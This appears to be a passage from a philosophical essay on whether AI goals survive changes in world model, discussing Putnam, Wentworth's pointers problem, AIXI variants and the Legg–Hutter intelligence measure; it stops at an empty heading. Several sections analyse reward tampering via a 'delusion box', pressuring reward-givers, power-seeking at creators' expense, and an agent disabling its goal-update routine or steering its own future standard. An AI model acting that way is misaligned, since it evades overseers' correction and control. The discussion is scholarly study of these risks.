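| Own a gold ring | Gold is a chemical element with 79 protons in each atom | Rejects an alloy that would have fooled the old jewellers | Faithful reinterpretation |
| Own a gold ring | The same chemistry | Decides that any shiny yellow metal will do | Value drift |
| Survive | A machine can scan a person, destroy the body and build an exact copy | Steps into the machine | Unsettled |

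In the second row, the buyer had always trusted better assayers over her own eyes, so a still better assay fits her old standard. In the third, the same standard still identifies gold, but she has stopped caring about it.

The last row is unsettled because we ordinarily identify people by their bodies, memories and character, which normally stay together. We have no established way to decide which matters most when they separate. Some AI systems might face this question from the start. Kulveit (2025), in *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology*, says that AIs don't need to think of themselves as a single running instance, though they may learn to from us. If a machine wanted to preserve itself, "itself" could mean the current conversation, the program or every copy of the program.

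Applying the test takes judgment. Hao discusses a similar rule that Putnam proposed for words. When a speaker's description fails because of a factual error, we should assume the speaker would accept a reasonable reformulation. Putnam thought that under this rule, "electron" in Niels Bohr's early work referred to something real, but "phlogiston" did not. Hao objects that Putnam never gives a satisfying criterion for which reformulations are reasonable. An agent's past behaviour partly supplies this criterion, but people can still disagree about which standard the behaviour reveals.

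### What happens to people

Humans have gone through several large changes of world model, so perhaps we can learn from what happened to their goals. Wei Dai, in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model and its utility function are both defined in terms of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the world model with one based on particle physics. Nothing in the new model matches the utility function's definition of a coin, so the robot crashes.

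People learn particle physics without losing their values. Dai's explanation is that we keep our everyday model of the world, along with the values that depend on it, and add a few rules for consulting physics when we need to. We therefore don't have to decide which patterns of particles are pain, or which are ourselves.

One commenter replied that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made them any harder to eat. Dai's explanation predicts this, but we can infer very little from it about an agent that has replaced its everyday model with one that contains only atoms. Dai also doubts that our method would still work for people who had vast numbers of copies or had merged into group minds.

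The LessWrong forum's wiki gives loss of faith in God as a clear example of an ontological crisis in humans. Dai considers it a mild case at most. Removing God from the world model leaves oneself, other people and ordinary objects in it, whereas particle physics has none of these among its basic entities. But a small change to the ontology can have large effects. Another commenter pointed out that if a believer always put avoiding God's displeasure first, their other values would have had almost no influence until that concern disappeared.

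A monk might run a soup kitchen because he wants to do God's will, and keep it open after he loses his faith. His behavior would look the same whether or not his values had changed. If he would once have closed the kitchen at God's command without regret, then by his old standard his goal was God's will, and his new devotion to the poor is value drift, even if we admire it. If he would have hated to close it, he probably cared about the poor for their own sake all along.

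William Gillis draws a bolder conclusion from human experience in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016). He thinks people get through ontological crises because they don't have a single fixed utility function. Different parts of the mind, active at different times and in different moods, each respond to the new picture of the world. Some of these responses fail, and the mind merges the rest. This makes people resilient, but it also lets their values drift.

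Gillis then argues that if only minds like this can survive ontological crises, any AI capable of pioneering science must be open to value drift too. A machine rigidly committed to making paperclips couldn't do the radical thinking it would need to take over the world. If he is right, (d) fails for the most capable agents, and (b) fails for any that hold rigidly to a goal like that.

The argument depends heavily on its conditional, though. Gillis gives no evidence that drift is the only method available, even to humans, and Dai has described another. A physicist can give up one theory of matter after another and still care about the same family, because the family was never part of the theory. Generalising from famous cases is also a problem. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog *Bayesian Investor*, observes that people usually illustrate these crises with examples where it is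 fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve them.

### What would connect a machine to its target?

Oscar's word "water" referred to H₂O because he lived among lakes of it and spoke a language in which other people had used the word for it. A machine can also have causal contact with its target, through cameras that record thousands of paperclips or training on photographs of them, but that contact alone doesn't determine what its goal is about.

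Hao adapts an example about a gardener, Smith, who finds his lettuces destroyed and names the culprit Snowwhite. The next morning his teacup is broken. Smith has no reason to say that Snowwhite did or didn't break it unless he has some idea of what Snowwhite is like, perhaps from tooth marks or footprints. Without that, he can't apply the name to anything beyond the destroyed lettuces.

Petersen's point that a sample doesn't show which similarities matter is an example of what philosophers call the qua problem. A training photograph shows a paperclip, a piece of bent wire, an office product and a pattern of pixels, and the machine has causal contact with all four.

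One solution is to give the machine a description of the similarity that matters. Another is to have it defer to people. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, but when he says "elm" he still means elms, because he relies on people who know the difference. A machine might likewise aim to make whatever competent English speakers call paperclips. This would tie its goal more closely to human usage than any list of features would, provided it kept deferring to people after it had learned far more about the world than they had. The goal would also inherit any vagueness in the word.

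Designers would need to be careful about how the goal refers to a sample. Putnam contrasts two ways of understanding a definition that points to a glass of water:

- **World-relative:** in any possible world, water is whatever is the same liquid as the contents of the glass *in that world*.
- **Rigid:** in any possible world, water is whatever is the same liquid as the contents of the glass *in the actual world*.

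He argues that we use the rigid version. The difference is easy to overlook in conversation, but it could matter a great deal for a machine whose goal is to get as much as possible of whatever is in its sample jar. If that goal is world-relative, the machine could replace the water in the jar with sand and count every desert toward its goal. Changing the contents would achieve nothing if the goal is rigid, because it would still refer to water.

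John Wentworth describes a more general version of the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He models a person as an agent whose values depend on latent variables, the parts of a world model that the agent infers rather than observes. Trees and other people's happiness are both latent variables in this sense. We want other people to be happy, not just to look happy to us. But these variables belong to our model, and some may correspond to nothing outside it. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful AI should do.

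The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another agent's world model, correspond to the variables in a person's world model that the person cares about, and to say what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the person's model may make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, the things the person values may not be defined in it. Watching the person's choices won't fully solve the problem, because people care about some things they can't affect. Asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds could be worse. If they rank a world lower when they see mass graves on the news, the AI may learn to prefer worlds where genocides go unreported.

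Wentworth is more hopeful about trees, because even an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree is informative about others. The concept of a tree therefore picks out a pattern that helps anyone who uses it make predictions. Putnam's same-liquid relation has a similar basis, since what we learn about one sample of water generally applies to others. A goal about such a pattern has a good chance of surviving an ontological shift, because a more accurate model is likely to include the pattern in some form.

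The pointers problem is about an AI trying to serve a person, but an agent that has changed its ontology is in much the same position with respect to its earlier self. Its one advantage is that it may be able to inspect its old world model directly, whereas Wentworth's AI sees mostly behaviour. But a complete record of the old model would include the variable for ghosts as well as the one for trees, and the earlier agent would have taken both to be real. For its goal to stay the same as its capability grows, as (d) claims, the agent needs a target that still exists in its new ontology and something like Yudkowsky's rule to make it keep valuing that target under a new description.

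## Can a goal be defined so that learning cannot alter it?

Translating a goal into a new ontology requires a rule, and the rule may give a bad answer or several answers. Giving the agent a goal that no discovery could affect would be simpler. A goal about percepts looks promising because an agent can revise all its beliefs about what causes its percepts without changing the percepts themselves.

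### Goals about percepts

De Blanc points out that one part of an agent's ontology, the set of possible percept sequences, stays the same, and that AIXI relies on this by pursuing only the reward in its percepts.

Even this depends on the agent keeping the same sensors. Suppose its goal is to see a white screen through a black-and-white camera. If it upgrades to a colour camera, pale yellow and pale blue screens that used to look white will look different, and the goal's definition doesn't determine whether they count as white. De Blanc leaves the problem of replacing sensors to others. A reward avoids the difficulty as long as the same channel keeps delivering a number.

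Another reason De Blanc is dissatisfied with rewards is that they are only a proxy for what an agent's builders care about, which is what the agent does to the world. He would rather put what the builders care about into the utility function than into an external system that the agent may try to manipulate.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reports an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that makes this worry precise. They imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. As part of each action, the agent can send the box a program that rewrites the agent's next observation, including the reward. The agent can then give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whatever happens outside.

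At first the agent doesn't know whether there is a box. Let P be the probability it assigns to there being one, and suppose that in a world with a box it could earn an average reward of 0.8 per step without using it. If the agent tries to use the box, its expected reward per step is at least P. If it doesn't, its expected reward per step is at most 0.8P + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. Trying the box is better once P is above about 0.83, and the agent can raise P that far by exploring.

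Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that aims to reach a certain observation, or to predict its observations correctly, would also use the box, though Hibbard notes that their arguments are not complete proofs. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge by looking for improbable histories, but Hibbard considers that goal too specialised to help designers much.

When one of these agents starts using the box, it keeps the same goal and has only learned a new way to achieve it. Percept goals therefore satisfy (d), the claim that an agent's goal stays the same as its capability grows, but this would be little help to a designer who wanted paperclips.

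Petersen suggests making the proxy harder to cheat. A paperclip maximiser that gets its reward from a camera may learn to stare at photographs of paperclips. If it also had to satisfy several other signals, making paperclips might be easier than faking all the signals at once. He thinks we evolved something similar, with separate rewards for eating, mating and so on. But he accepts that extra signals are less likely to help if a system can redesign itself and short-circuit them from the inside.

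Later researchers call such behaviour reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. An agent could do this without a delusion box, for example by putting pressure on the people who supply its reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) cites a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne to support the broader claim that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, no matter what form of reward they chose.

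### Which goals can a reward express?

A defender of rewards could reply that these are problems with how the reward is delivered, and that a reliable reward could still express any goal. The second claim is roughly Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that we can think of everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to be true. It treats a goal as preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, or between gambles over histories. It proves that a suitable reward exists if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms.

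The first four axioms are the standard ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for expected utility:

- The agent can compare any two gambles, even if it is indifferent between them.
- Its preferences don't go round in circles.
- Mixing the same third possibility into two gambles doesn't change which one it prefers.
- If it ranks three gambles from best to worst, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

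The fifth axiom is new. It says that putting the same step, t, in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step. Together the axioms imply that utility has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for step t and h is the rest of the history.

The fifth axiom rules out, for example, the goal of a night guard who should visit the north and south gates on alternate nights, if his latest observation doesn't show where he went the night before. Visiting the south gate should earn him more reward than visiting the north gate after a night at the north gate, and less after a night at the south gate. No reward based only on his latest observation and action can meet both requirements.

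The guard's preferences satisfy the first four axioms, so some utility function represents them. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward equal to the change in that utility at each step would capture these preferences. But calculating this reward may require remembering the entire past.

Other goals violate at least one of the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal can violate the third and fourth axioms if it combines maximising one quantity with a strict limit on the expected total of another, such as making as many deliveries as possible while keeping expected accidents below some level. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws attention to goals that involve values we can't compare or measure on a common scale, which a reward also cannot express. For instance, someone who finds justice and mercy incomparable does not satisfy the first axiom.

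The theorem therefore shows which preferences over histories a reward can capture. Bowling and colleagues assume that a goal concerns histories, so the theorem leaves open whether such preferences can capture a goal about the world. They also consider a designer who observes more than the agent does and calculates its reward. The agent can then pursue things it can't see, but the designer's preferences are still about the designer's own observations.

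### Goals about whole histories

If a reward is too restrictive, a designer can replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over complete histories. The resulting family of agents supports claim (b), that a capable agent can have any goal, and Wyeth and Hutter put it on a rigorous footing. Their agent chooses the policy π that maximises

V(π) = expected value of u(history)

where AIXI's usual mixture of programs supplies the probabilities.

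Some of these programs eventually stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Wyeth and Hutter consider two interpretations of a program stopping. In what they call the death interpretation, the interaction ends, so u has to assign a number to finite histories as well as infinite ones. In the other, the agent doesn't know what comes next, and they use a kind of average called a Choquet integral, which assumes the worst possible continuation.

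The interpretation can affect what the agent should do. In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves with each later step. If silence is death, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3. But if silence is ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. Always choosing action 2 then has a value of 4/3, which makes it the better policy.

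The two interpretations agree when 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, because the worst continuation then adds nothing. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in this case their pessimistic average equals AIXI's usual discounted sum of rewards, so the familiar AIXI is a member of the new family.

They also require u to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to within any margin, however small. In their example of what can go wrong, an agent can collect one reward at any time. The reward at step t is 1 − 1/t, so it is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so there is no best policy. This utility function is not continuous, because even after a million steps of waiting the agent could still end up with almost 1 or with 0.

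Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists, but it excludes some goals. With finitely many possible percepts and actions, a continuous utility function can't grow without limit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a paperclip maximiser that values every clip equally, however many it makes and however long it takes, though it does cover one that gives later clips less and less weight, provided the history shows how many clips there are.

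Wyeth and Hutter make progress on (b) by proving that for every continuous u, there is an agent that does best by u. For some other choices of u, no such agent exists. The result also bears on (d), because an agent in this family has its whole utility function before it learns anything, and discarding a program from its mixture changes only the probabilities. Premise 1 of the objection, that an agent represents its final goal using the concepts of its world model, is therefore false for these agents.

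Their goals are still about histories, however.

### Two worlds with the same history

Suppose an agent wants a forest to grow on a distant planet. It sends seeds there, but the planet is so far away that no signal will ever return. The seeds may grow into a forest or die on bare rock, and the agent will perceive and do the same things either way. Any utility function defined on its history of percepts and actions must therefore give both outcomes the same utility, even though the agent cares only about whether the forest grows.

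A utility function over histories can express a goal about the world exactly only if the history always settles whether the goal has been achieved. It does for "Launch a pod on Monday" if the agent always knows what day it is, but not for "Grow a forest there."

The designer could still use the probability of a forest. If seeds have an 80% chance of growing from a steel pod and a 30% chance from a ceramic one, histories that include a steel launch would get 0.8 and those with a ceramic launch 0.3. The history includes everything the agent learns, so the numbers can also reflect new evidence. A history in which the agent discovers that steel poisons the seedlings and then launches a steel pod anyway might get only 0.1.

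An agent with this utility function gains nothing from a delusion box. If it programs the box to show it a picture of trees, its history includes the programming, so it knows that the picture is not evidence of a forest. The problem with Ring and Orseau's agents is therefore that their utility functions assign the same utility to a fake observation as to a real one, not simply that their utility depends on a history.

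But the designer has to assign a utility to each history, based on which worlds are probable given that history and which of those worlds contain a forest. Some histories will include discoveries in biology that the designer never imagined, and in some of them it will be unclear whether the things growing on the planet are trees. The designer would need to settle all these cases in advance. Learning cannot alter the resulting utility function, but only because the designer has already translated "forest" into every ontology the agent might adopt.

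### Goals about the world

Hibbard's model-based utility functions give this work to the agent. The agent first finds the most probable model of its environment, q, given its history, h. It then considers what the hidden states of the model might have been. If z is one possible sequence of hidden states, the utility of the history is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

This is the average utility of the possible hidden states, weighted by how probable they are. In Hibbard's example, his dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is pleased that they are reasonably happy. He evaluates his model of the dogs, not what he can currently see or hear.

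One of his two test cases is essentially a coin that someone tosses every four steps. The agent gets 1 point whenever it correctly predicts the next state of the coin. It normally sees the coin, but it can replace what it sees with an image of its choice. If it watches the coin, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it always uses the fake image, it loses track of the coin and averages 0.5, so it keeps watching the coin. An agent that got its points for predicting its own *observations* would use the fake image instead, because it would always be right about an image it had chosen.

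Hibbard concludes that agents like this avoid delusion because they need accurate information about the things they care about. He acknowledges that he shows this by example and does not prove it for a broad class of agents. The argument also doesn't apply in a completely predictable world, where an agent that has learned the rules gains no new information by observing.

The difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification, such as a description or a set of images, to match to something in its model. If the goal is the health of a man called John Smith, the designer might supply his name, address and photographs. The utility function could then be 1 when Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise.

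Hibbard admits that the specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning to look for a match. It may also match several things, and the match may change as the agent learns. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid serious trouble. That seems reasonable for recognising Smith, who will probably be part of any good model of his street. It is less reasonable for "healthy", which already covers many different conditions and could be split further as medicine improves.

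### Maximising a goal while updating it

Hibbard (2015) later argued in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent's model is always an approximation, so a utility function based on it only approximates what the designers intended. The agent should therefore update both the model and the utility function as it learns. But it chooses its actions by its *current* utility function, which may give it a reason to prevent the update.

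Suppose Smith's machine currently judges health by temperature and pulse. Its designers gave it a routine that revises its model every night and then works out what "healthy" corresponds to in the revised model. The machine predicts that the routine will soon take blood sugar into account. The machine will then spend less time on temperature and pulse, and its score by the current standard will fall from 0.9 to 0.8. The update would be better for Smith, but the machine can keep the higher score by disabling the routine.

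Hibbard proved in his earlier paper that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not choose to modify its utility function. This is a formal result related to Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity. It is welcome when a modification would corrupt the function, but by the same reasoning the agent will not choose a modification that would correct it.

The designers could instead have the machine judge each future by the standard it will have by then. The machine would no longer object to updates, but it might try to influence them. For example, it might study only books that define health as a normal temperature, so that its standard would be easy to meet.

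The agent with the forest avoids both problems because its designer has fixed in advance how every possible discovery affects its utility. It can't expect to raise its estimate of the probability of a forest just by choosing which evidence to look at, because before it looks, the average of the estimates it might end up with equals its present estimate. Smith's machine lacks this protection because it has no single utility function covering all its possible models.

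Hibbard offers a two-stage design as a partial remedy. A first system builds a model of people and their surroundings but does not act on its own. Separate helpers, each talking to only one person, provide the actions it needs to learn from. A second system then acts on a utility function it derives from the model. The designers can give the first system more time and computing power if they want a more accurate model before anything acts on it.

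This reduces the initial error but doesn't remove the conflict. If medicine advances after the second system starts work, it will face the same choice between its current standard and a better one. Hibbard considers the design only one approach and prefers a more general one in which the agent also models itself.

### An exact specification

If updating causes these problems, a designer might try to write a specification so exact that it never needs updating. Petersen suggests that a goal might stay fixed if it called for objects of a certain alloy, shape and size, each within stated tolerances, and did not mention their purpose. This would answer most of his questions about paperclips. Staples would not count because they have the wrong shape, and a clip 20 nanometres long would not count because it is the wrong size. A clip in a world without paper would count as much as any other.

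Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too, and this applies even to a length. The definition of a metre involves light, a vacuum and the second, each of which has its own definition. If the theories behind these definitions turn out to be wrong or confused, a machine whose goal is specified in metres will have to reinterpret the goal or give it up as meaningless.

The reply is correct in principle, but the size of the effect matters. A small correction to the theory of light would not change which clips pass an inspection with a tolerance of a tenth of a millimetre, and even relativity makes no practical difference to clips in a box. Relativity does matter for a 30-millimetre clip that flies past lengthwise at 60% of the speed of light. The clip measures 24 millimetres to someone standing still and 30 to someone travelling with it, so a specification that requires a length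 between 25 and 35 millimetres no longer determines whether it counts.

Petersen also asks whether structurally identical clips in a computer simulation would count. The phrase "this alloy" seems to exclude them, but if the machine came to believe that its own world was a simulation, all the alloy it had ever handled would, on that view, be a pattern of computation. It might then conclude that it could make more alloy by running the same pattern on another computer.

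Defining a goal in exact terms therefore protects it well in the conditions the designer had in mind, but less well in other conditions, which a very capable agent is more likely than most to reach. The paperclip specification also stays stable partly because it leaves out what a paperclip is for, which is what most buyers care about, so the specification is a proxy, like a reward.

### Must a designer choose between stability and relevance?

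These attempts suggest that a goal about percepts or histories stays the same whatever the agent learns, but may have little to do with what the designer wanted. A goal about the world can be what the designer wanted, but something has to connect it to each new world model, and learning can alter that connection.

The dilemma does not apply to some goals. Hibbard notes that a designer can write a complete model of an environment like chess in advance. The goal of proving a particular theorem in a fixed formal system is similar, because no discovery about the physical world will change which strings of symbols are proofs. But these are special cases, and (b) is supposed to cover more or less any goal.

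A goal might also be protected from learning by defining it as a list of instructions. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that if the goal is to behave in one particular way in each situation, a reward of 1 for the right action and −1 for any other will express it. Learning more about the world won't change which action is right, as long as the agent can still recognise the situations. But the designer has to work out the right behaviour beforehand. Bowling and colleagues object that defining goals by behaviour leaves little use for intelligence beyond carrying out the definition.

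The more important gap is that the two sides of the dilemma overlap. Hibbard's formula takes a history and returns a number, so a model-based utility function is a function of histories. The procedure for finding Smith and assessing his health can stay the same while the agent learns, even though what it picks out in the agent's model changes. The goal is therefore stable if we identify it with the procedure, but not if we identify it with what the procedure currently picks out.

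A procedure that looks for whatever is the same substance as a sample of diamond should keep finding diamond as chemistry improves. But a procedure that looks for health may find different things as medicine changes, and each could be a reasonable result. Keeping the procedure fixed therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays faithful to the intended goal. The designer has to choose the procedure without knowing which ontologies it will meet, and has to make the agent care about the procedure's future results without giving the agent a reason to manipulate them.

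This is a difficulty for (c), the claim that no goal is harder to combine with capability than another. An agent that wants reward needs no such procedure, an agent that wants diamonds may need only a fairly simple one, and an agent that wants Smith to be healthy needs one that can handle future discoveries. A defender of (c) could reply that the need for a procedure is part of the difficulty of achieving the goal. That reply is no stronger here than it was against Taylor, because an agent that wants Smith's health for its own sake has nobody to ask what counts as healthy.

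## Does the intelligence measure itself depend on a choice of representation?

Anyone who measures intelligence with the Legg–Hutter formula has to choose a reference machine, much as designers who want an agent to pursue something in the world have to choose the terms that define it. The formula gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the language of the machine that runs it. Each environment also includes a rule for giving out rewards, so the choice of machine affects which goals count most towards an agent's score.

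### Two lamps, two languages

Suppose there are two lamps. At each step a coin toss turns the left lamp on or off, and the agent sees the result before it sets the right lamp. There are two possible reward rules. The right-lamp rule rewards the agent when the right lamp is on, and the matching rule rewards it when both lamps are on or both are off.

One language has the words LEFT, RIGHT and EQUALS, each of which takes 2 bits. In this language the right-lamp rule is just RIGHT, at 2 bits, while the matching rule is LEFT EQUALS RIGHT, at 6 bits. Another language has the words LEFT, MATCH and EQUALS. Now the matching rule takes 2 bits and the right-lamp rule takes 6, because the only way to express it is LEFT EQUALS MATCH. (If the left lamp is off and the lamps don't match, for example, the right lamp must be on.)

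The two languages are equally simple, since each has three words and can express everything the other can. But if we ignore the rest of the program, which is the same in every case, a 2-bit rule has a weight of 1/4 and a 6-bit rule 1/64. Agent D always turns the right lamp on, and agent E always copies the left lamp. Each agent gets all the available reward under one rule and half of it under the other.

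| Language | Weight of right-lamp rule | Weight of matching rule | D's score | E's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With RIGHT | 1/4 | 1/64 | 0.258 | 0.141 |
| With MATCH | 1/64 | 1/4 | 0.141 | 0.258 |

So the choice of language decides which agent is more intelligent.

An agent that noticed when it was rewarded could work out which rule applied, and would beat both D and E in either language. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness claim more generally that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score highly on any reference machine, provided they can train on sample environments before the test. They accept that the choice of machine matters for more limited agents, and that no machine is canonical.

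Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". They also conceded that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank, and suggested limiting the machine's complexity. They reported that, for the simple agents they considered, choosing among natural reference machines did not affect the ranking much.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how much the choice of machine can distort the measure without such a limit. For any environment, such as chess against a strong opponent, Hibbard constructs a machine that runs it when the program is the single digit 1. Programs for all other environments must start with a long string of zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and with ten or more zeros, all other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001. Deep Blue, which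 Legg and Hutter expected to do very badly on their measure, would get one of the highest possible scores if the measure used this machine.

Giving every environment the same weight doesn't help. Hibbard considers all the deterministic worlds that have a given number of states and never return to an earlier state within the time limit, and proves that every agent gets the same average reward across them. Learning is useless across these worlds because the past doesn't help an agent predict the future. A measure can only distinguish between agents if it gives some environments more weight than others.

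Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum stops a few tiny environments from dominating the score. *AI Evaluation* (2014) also identifies this dominance as a reason the measure depends so much on the machine. The numerical operations make the environments more like the physical world. This is a sensible way to design a test, but it gives up neutrality between all computable worlds.

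### Why prediction is different from action

AIXI learns by weighting programs and dropping the ones that fail, an approach that comes from Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences. A Solomonoff predictor also depends on a reference machine, but only mildly. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain why in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

Any universal machine can imitate any other if it has a translation program, or compiler, so switching machines adds at most the compiler's length, say 500 bits, to the complexity of any sequence (the invariance theorem). For a sequence that follows a computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most some multiple of the sequence's complexity. An unlucky choice of machine can therefore add only a limited number of mistakes, however long the sequence continues. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that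 the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and recommends starting the sequence with everything we already know.

The same 500 bits matter much more to an intelligence score, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

A further problem is that AIXI only sees the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor finds out the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly. If AIXI expects disaster behind a door because of its starting weights, or prior, it won't open the door and will never learn that there was treasure behind it. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards from its own behaviour but not, in general, the rewards it would have got by doing something else. They conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem, and they construct two priors to show why.

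### The indifference prior

The indifference prior is for an AIXI that cares only about its first *m* steps. Suppose it has two actions, left and right, and *m* is 3. Leike and Hutter modify an ordinary reference machine so that every program must begin with a three-digit key. Each digit determines whether the machine passes on AIXI's action at that step unchanged or swaps left and right.

The eight possible keys all have the same length and therefore the same weight. Whatever three actions AIXI takes, each key turns them into a different one of the eight possible action sequences. AIXI doesn't know which key applies, so it expects the same reward from every plan. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

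This result is narrow. Leike and Hutter have to design the machine for a particular lifetime, and it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer. If AIXI lived longer on the same machine, the theorem would no longer apply. They point out that even Solomonoff prediction has a similar weakness, since a bound on mistakes is useless if it exceeds the number of predictions.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior does not need a fixed lifetime. Leike and Hutter choose any computable policy, however foolish, and define an environment that enforces it. As long as AIXI follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of all environments. If AIXI departs from the policy, its reward is 0 forever, which they call "hell". The new prior gives most of the weight to the enforcing environment and a little to the ordinary mixture.

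As long as AIXI obeys the policy, the enforcing environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no evidence can reduce its belief in hell. If the enforcing environment starts with a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary mixture with 0.005, AIXI will remain about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. On a scale where the best possible future is worth 1, disobeying can't be worth more than 0.0099, so AIXI will obey whenever it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01.

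In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly, but its dogma is a policy that gets only one digit in three right. AIXI follows this policy and does worse than random guessing, which would get half right. An AIXI that cared only about the next reward would not follow the policy, because it would give no weight to going to hell later.

The consequences for the Legg–Hutter measure are severe:

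- If we keep the measure fixed and give AIXI a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy, AIXI scores close to the minimum.
- If we keep AIXI fixed, we can change the measure so that nearly all the weight is on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, although other agents score close to 1.
- For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some universal prior gives that policy a score close to the maximum.

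In 2012 Hutter called AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined". Three years later he and Leike concluded that it is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

Pareto optimality compares agents without using weights, but it does not distinguish between them when the set includes all computable environments. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that *every* policy is Pareto optimal in this set, because for any policy there are environments that reward it and punish its rivals.

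### Can we rule out the strange machines?

An obvious reply is that nobody would use these machines. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, and hope their results will help people work out what a natural machine is. But a machine can be contrived without being complicated.

Suppose we accept a machine only if there is a short compiler in each direction between it and some standard machine. This would exclude the indifference prior for a long lifetime, since a million steps require a million-digit key. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude, because with the numbers above, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about 7 extra bits. The compiler in the other direction has to describe the policy, but the policy "do nothing" has a very short description. Leike and Hutter also object that a rule like this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

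Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with shorter compilers making a move more likely, and looked for a stable set of probabilities that would show which machines are simplest overall. Legg and Hutter mentioned his early work as a possible way to make the weights objective, but no such stable set exists. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) still describes the choice of machine as a big open question, and adds the Gödel prior as a third bad example.

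Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines partly constrain the measure, because a policy of doing nothing would score 0 on them, like any other policy that ignores rewards. But we could build a symmetric version of Hibbard's machine that gives nearly all the weight to chess and to chess with the rewards reversed. A program that could only play chess, either to win or to lose, would then have an excellent score.

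Another option, suggested in the forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, is to update the weights on data from our universe before using them to measure how powerful an agent would be here. That should reduce how much the choice of language affects which worlds count, as updating does in Solomonoff prediction.

It won't do the same for goals. Suppose we record the two lamps for a year, without recording any rewards. How the lamps behave doesn't determine how much it matters whether they match, so the record will fit the right-lamp rule and the matching rule equally well, and one rule will still have 16 times the weight of the other. We could include records of what people have been paid for, but then the measure would give more weight to the goals of whoever paid them.

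### Putting the weights in plain view

One response is to make the choice openly. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defines intelligence relative to two assumed distributions, one over environments and one over goals. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) gives his formula, which, leaving out the sum over time periods, is roughly:

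Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is the reward agent π can expect when it has that goal. Goertzel also limits the sum to periods that suit the goal, which rules out, for example, judging a plan to grow an oak tree after a week.

In the lamp example, D and E both score 0.75 when the two rules have equal weights. If the matching rule has a weight of 0.8, E scores 0.9 and D scores 0.6. The difference comes from the weights, so we can explain it without examining the vocabulary of a programming language.

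Goertzel's agents also receive the current goal as an input, so they don't have to infer it from rewards. But they have to understand this input, which may bring back the source of failure that Legg and Hutter used rewards to avoid.

This framework still defines a goal as a function of the interaction history, so it can't fully capture goals like growing a forest on a planet that sends back no signal. The post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* proposed replacing rewards with an average over utility functions. A commenter raised a similar difficulty, saying that preferences are about states of the world, which an agent usually can't observe in full.

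### Agents inside the world

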